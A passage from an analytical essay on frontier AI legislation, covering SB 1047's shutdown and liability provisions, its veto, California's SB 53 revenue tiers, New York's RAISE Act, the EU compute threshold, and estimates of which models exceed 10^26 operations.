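Many critics also feared a "kill switch". Li thought programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete, and Lofgren said no entrepreneur would want a product whose underlying model could disappear at any time. On August 11, Wiener told Lofgren what he had told critics in May, that the shutdown duty didn't apply to released copies.

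He was right about the intent, though a16z had found a gap in the wording. The July text limited the shutdown duty to *derivatives* under the developer's control, but didn't limit it in the same way for covered models themselves. Since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, the duty probably didn't cover a downloaded copy anyway. In August, legislators added the missing limit for covered models, which should have ended the argument. A startup renting access to a model on a developer's servers could still lose that access in a shutdown, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model with or without such a law.

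Wiener also told Lofgren that the bill didn't apply to startups, because it covered only models costing over $100 million and derivatives that someone had overhauled at great expense. At the time, the text had no cost condition for fine-tuning, so his claim about derivatives was true only because of the price of computing then. He didn't address her prediction that liability for other people's misuse would discourage releases.

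The August amendments partly addressed this. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and listed what courts should consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The change undercut the complaint in the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards" even if someone removed all its protections. The bill hadn't required that before August either, since it defined reasonable assurance as less than certainty.

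An open-weight developer could have shown reasonable care. It could have removed its model's safeguards, fine-tuned the model on dangerous material and measured how much the result helped an attacker. If it helped very little, the developer would have had a good case for release. The developer couldn't test everything a stranger with $9 million might do, but the standard didn't require that. Comparison with other developers might have been less favorable, because many makers of similarly powerful models kept their weights private and could point to monitoring that an open release doesn't allow.

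The amendments also limited critical harms to those that a model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer wouldn't be liable. This rule is sensible, but it gives the least protection to the developer of the best open model, whose weights startups would most want, because no other open model can provide equivalent help.

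Supporters' last reply, which Wiener had also made in May, was that existing law already exposed developers to lawsuits. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to the final bill, pointed to tort law (the law of civil wrongs), which makes people pay for foreseeable harm caused by their carelessness. a16z had objected that contracts between software companies and their users often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That objection is weak for critical harms, because the victims of a biological attack have no contract with the model's developer and their losses aren't purely economic. But a16z was right that the bill added things tort law lacked, including a compulsory audit and fines based on training cost. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would have had to consider those too, even if its liability to victims stayed about the same.

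Zvi defended the basic allocation of responsibility. He argued that if any fine-tuning at all released the original developer, open-weight developers would never be responsible for anything, because they could add safeguards that were trivial to remove. This argument is hard to answer, because someone who strips the safeguards from a model for a few hundred dollars has contributed almost none of its dangerous ability and probably couldn't pay for the damage.

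### A gap in the final definition

The August drafters may have accidentally exempted cheap fine-tunes from the definition of a derivative. In the final text, that definition included a copy of a covered model "fine-tuned using a quantity of computing power not exceeding three times 10^25" operations. It then required that this be computing power "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds" $10 million.

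Read literally, the clause made a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. The startup's $2 million version would have been neither a new covered model nor, through this clause, a derivative of the old one. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations (or 1.4 × 10^25 in 8-bit), so the clause would have applied only to fine-tuning that used between that amount and 3 × 10^25 operations. If prices had fallen far enough for 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million, the clause would not have applied to any fine-tuned copy.

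Supporters didn't read it this way. Zvi wrote that fine-tunes below $10 million were "the responsibility of the original developer", and the section-by-section summary defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. The law firm Pillsbury also listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning the cost condition. The most likely explanation is that the drafters pasted the same condition into two clauses, although it made sense only in the clause that defines a new covered model.

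A lab accused of releasing a dangerous model would have pointed to the literal wording, but that might not have helped much. The bill separately required developers to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning at any price, and a court could have found that the original covered model had materially enabled the harm. On either reading, the startup that did the $2 million fine-tune would have had no duties.

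### Whether the weights would have stayed private

Critics were still dissatisfied in August. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, calling the amendments "window dressing", and described a letter in which eight members of Congress repeated the warning about open models to Governor Newsom. Writing for Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, Sunny Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility passed to anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning, and that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Wiener gave similar answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). These replies were accurate but addressed other complaints. The members of Congress were worried about developers' liability for modifications, most of which would cost far less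 than $10 million.

Casado was wrong about the fine-tuners, because they had gained a permanent exemption that a16z had earlier said was missing. His argument was stronger for the companies releasing the weights.

Nobody in this exchange could show that those companies would have stopped. The closest thing to evidence was Meta's announcement in July that it would withhold its new multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, from Europe. Both Lofgren and a16z blamed European regulation. The episode makes the threat credible, but Meta was responding to different rules and kept the model out of one region, whereas published weights are difficult to keep out of California.

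The bill was also meant to make developers withhold some models. Withholding weights that would give attackers serious help with a biological weapon would deprive startups of a model they wanted, but it would also protect the public. The loss that should count against the bill is that of models that were safe enough to release, but whose developers couldn't be confident of persuading a court. The number of such models would have depended on how well developers could test for these dangers, and in 2024 even the bill's supporters accepted that the science was immature.

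The loss would have started with future models. The bill didn't cover Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model on a16z's list, so startups could have kept modifying it without the bill affecting them or Meta.

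## The veto and what later laws and models showed (September 2024 to December 2026)

California legislators "overwhelmingly passed" SB 1047 (Michigan Public, 2024), so its opponents turned to Governor Newsom. Eight members of Congress had already written to him in August. He vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill's thresholds covered too little. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill didn't account for how people used a model, for example whether they relied on it for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The message doesn't mention open-weight models or startups,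 whose founders had complained that the thresholds might cover them.

Newsom was writing about small models, not small companies. Michigan Public blurred this distinction by reporting that he thought "smaller upstarts" could be just as disruptive. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model for biology research even if a very large company had trained it.

Wiener had strengthened this objection by trying to reassure startups. Removing the performance test and adding dollar minimums made his claim about startups more accurate but left more potentially dangerous models outside the bill. Even the spring drafts wouldn't have fully satisfied Newsom, because their performance test used general benchmarks, and a model specialized in biology could do badly on those and still be dangerous.

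Supporters of the bill thought Newsom's reasoning was backwards. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that safety rules have to apply while a developer is building a model, because nobody can enforce limits on its use afterwards. Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to pass a second law, and vetoing the first leaves both large and small models unregulated. Newsom also didn't explain how California could regulate smaller models without placing duties on the small companies that build some of them, which was what the founders feared. He did agree with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

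### SB 53 and the revenue test

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a new approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for his next bill, SB 53.

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, with no financial threshold. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, then proposed a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. By September 11, when the committee analyzed the bill again, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million in response to opponents, and had created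 lighter duties for developers that met only the compute condition. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls these two groups "frontier developers" and "large frontier developers". The revenue figure includes affiliates' revenue and covers the previous calendar year.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
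|---|---|---|
| Test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Basic facts and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, and the developer must follow it and review it yearly |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same deadlines |
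| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No regular reports | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties from the Attorney General | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A startup in the first column therefore has legal duties, but the Attorney General can't fine it for ignoring them. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

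SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that had worried founders most, including the compulsory audit, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, so a ten-person firm doesn't take on duties by working for a frontier developer. Officials can't change the thresholds, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

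The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", which most naturally means that a startup adapting someone else's model counts only its own computing. One clause adds the computing for the original training run to that for later modifications, and a court could read it as applying to such a startup too. But the clause seems meant for developers that keep building on their own models.

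The Legislature largely conceded Newsom's point about smaller models in the law's findings, which said that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Newsom signed a law with much the same gap he had criticized in SB 1047. The gap is easier to defend in the new law, which mostly requires disclosure and so offers the public less assurance of safety.

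Revenue is a better test of whether a company is a startup than the cost of one training run. A company knows what it earned last year, but to calculate the cost of a run it has to work out the average price of a chip-hour and decide whether to count failed runs. A revenue test also exempts a young company that has spent most of its capital on one model and hasn't sold anything yet, which was the hardest case under SB 1047.

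A company with $5 billion from investors and the most dangerous model in the state doesn't have to publish a safety framework if its revenue last year was $200 million. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties only in January 2028. The affiliate rule covers some companies whose own revenue is too low, because a company must add the revenue of any other company that controls it. It doesn't have to add the revenue of investors who don't control it.

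SB 53 can also cover startups that SB 1047 would not have covered, because SB 53's lighter duties have no minimum training cost. A startup that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for $56 million, roughly the price of 8-bit training on H100s in November 2026, would have had no duties as a developer under SB 1047 but is a frontier developer under SB 53.

### New York and the European Union

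New York began with a rule closer to SB 1047. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered smaller models trained on those models' outputs (distillation) if the computing cost more than $5 million, which a startup could plausibly have spent.

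Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the act's scope with California's two tiers, including the same compute and revenue figures, and removed the distillation rule. As with SB 1047's performance test, legislators gave up a provision aimed at cheap, capable models and made the exemption for small companies clearer.

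New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost a large developer $3 million. Large developers must also register with a new state office and share its running costs. That office can consider further reporting requirements, so a startup in the lighter tier has somewhat less certainty than in California. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

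The European Union set its compute threshold ten times lower. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, on top of the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The presumption has no revenue or cost condition. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as a model's number of users or benchmark scores.

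The EU threshold has reached younger companies than California's has. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, founded in 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large 2. That is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's.

Companies that only modify models are much less likely to reach the EU's stricter tier. In mid-2025, Epoch AI interpreted the discussions to mean that regulators wouldn't treat a fine-tuned version separately unless it significantly changed the original model's risk. *Thomson* (2026) calculates that the larger model in its continued-training project took 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, and concludes that the stricter rules didn't apply.

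### Who has passed 10^26 operations

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. In a mid-2025 list of 33 models at or above 10^25, Epoch AI put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The only other estimate above California's threshold of 10^26 was a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Several models on the list had no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more models may have exceeded the threshold.

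In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz forecast that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, starting from three models above 3 × 10^25 operations. The forecast looks good at that level, since Epoch AI's list has a dozen models at or above it, though some, such as GPT-4o, were already out when the firm wrote. The list has one fairly solid case at the bill's higher threshold, and a second that is a guess.

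Grok-3, the best-supported case, complicates Wiener's claim that startups were not covered. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, so the company was less than two years old when it released the model. At $2 per H100-hour, the computing used to train Grok-3 would cost roughly $320 million to $640 million, well above SB 1047's cost threshold. The bill would therefore have imposed its full set of duties on a company that was a startup by age. But xAI was also spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, which is what Wiener meant by a large lab. Anthropic was about four years old when it released Claude Opus 4, and it also had the money of a large lab.

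Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its conservative and aggressive scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. One laboratory may train several of these models, so the number of companies could be smaller. The projections are hard to check when developers don't publish their training compute. If the numbers grow this fast, the compute test will become less useful for identifying companies at the frontier, and the revenue test will be the main protection for startups.

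Spending on the largest known training runs has grown more slowly than the earlier trend implied. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. At the earlier growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would have cost about twenty times as much. If GPT-4's computing cost about $80 million at cloud prices, the record is now around $800 million, and a company spending a tenth of that would be slightly below SB 1047's cost threshold. The public data therefore doesn't yet show the large group of covered companies that the earlier trend suggested.

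Laboratories may have bigger training runs that nobody outside them knows about. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $100 million training run would be about 1% of that.

In November 2026, 10^26 operations on H100s still cost close to SB 1047's $100 million threshold, at least for 16-bit training. *Thomson* lists the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's newer B200 as 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, more than twice the H100's. At 40% utilization, a 16-bit run of that size on B200s costs less than $100 million if each chip rents for under about $3.24 an hour.

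### Capable models below the threshold

Midha's prediction that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match larger ones has held up well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how leading companies used large amounts of computing for experiments that made training more efficient. Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

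The Chinese company DeepSeek is the clearest example. Training its DeepSeek-V3 model took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), about a thirtieth of California's threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee named R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, although it was probably far too small to count as one under the bill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another of the committee's four examples, was probably also below the threshold, since Epoch AI puts its training at about 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

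By December 2025, DeepSeek had a model about as capable as one that had probably crossed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one score, and gives DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 143.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 was an update of Claude Opus 4, the model with the speculative compute estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. V3.2 came from the same line as V3, and DeepSeek would have needed about thirty times V3's compute to reach 10^26. SB 1047's original performance test might well have covered V3.2.

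Developers can also get more out of a model after training by using more inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question. For example, they can let the model reason for longer or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the one in President Biden's since-revoked executive order ignore inference. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. SB 53 has the same gap. It counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but not for inference. It also doesn't require a company that distills a larger model to count the computing that went into the larger one.

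These results support half of Newsom's objection, that a fixed compute threshold misses very capable models. The evidence that these models are "equally or even more dangerous" is weaker, because they have tended to match the best models only after a delay. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's summary doesn't give GLM-5.3's training compute, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Even so, if a closed model could do serious damage, people could probably download a similar one about half a year later.

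Open-weight models have also stayed close to the frontier in general ability since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that they trail the best closed models by about four months. This is weak evidence of whether SB 1047 would have stopped companies from releasing weights, because SB 53 doesn't make them withhold risky models or answer for cheap modifications by strangers. SB 53 is probably also only a modest burden for large developers, since the Legislature found that the major ones already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold can put the required facts in the model card, which developers usually publish with a new model anyway.
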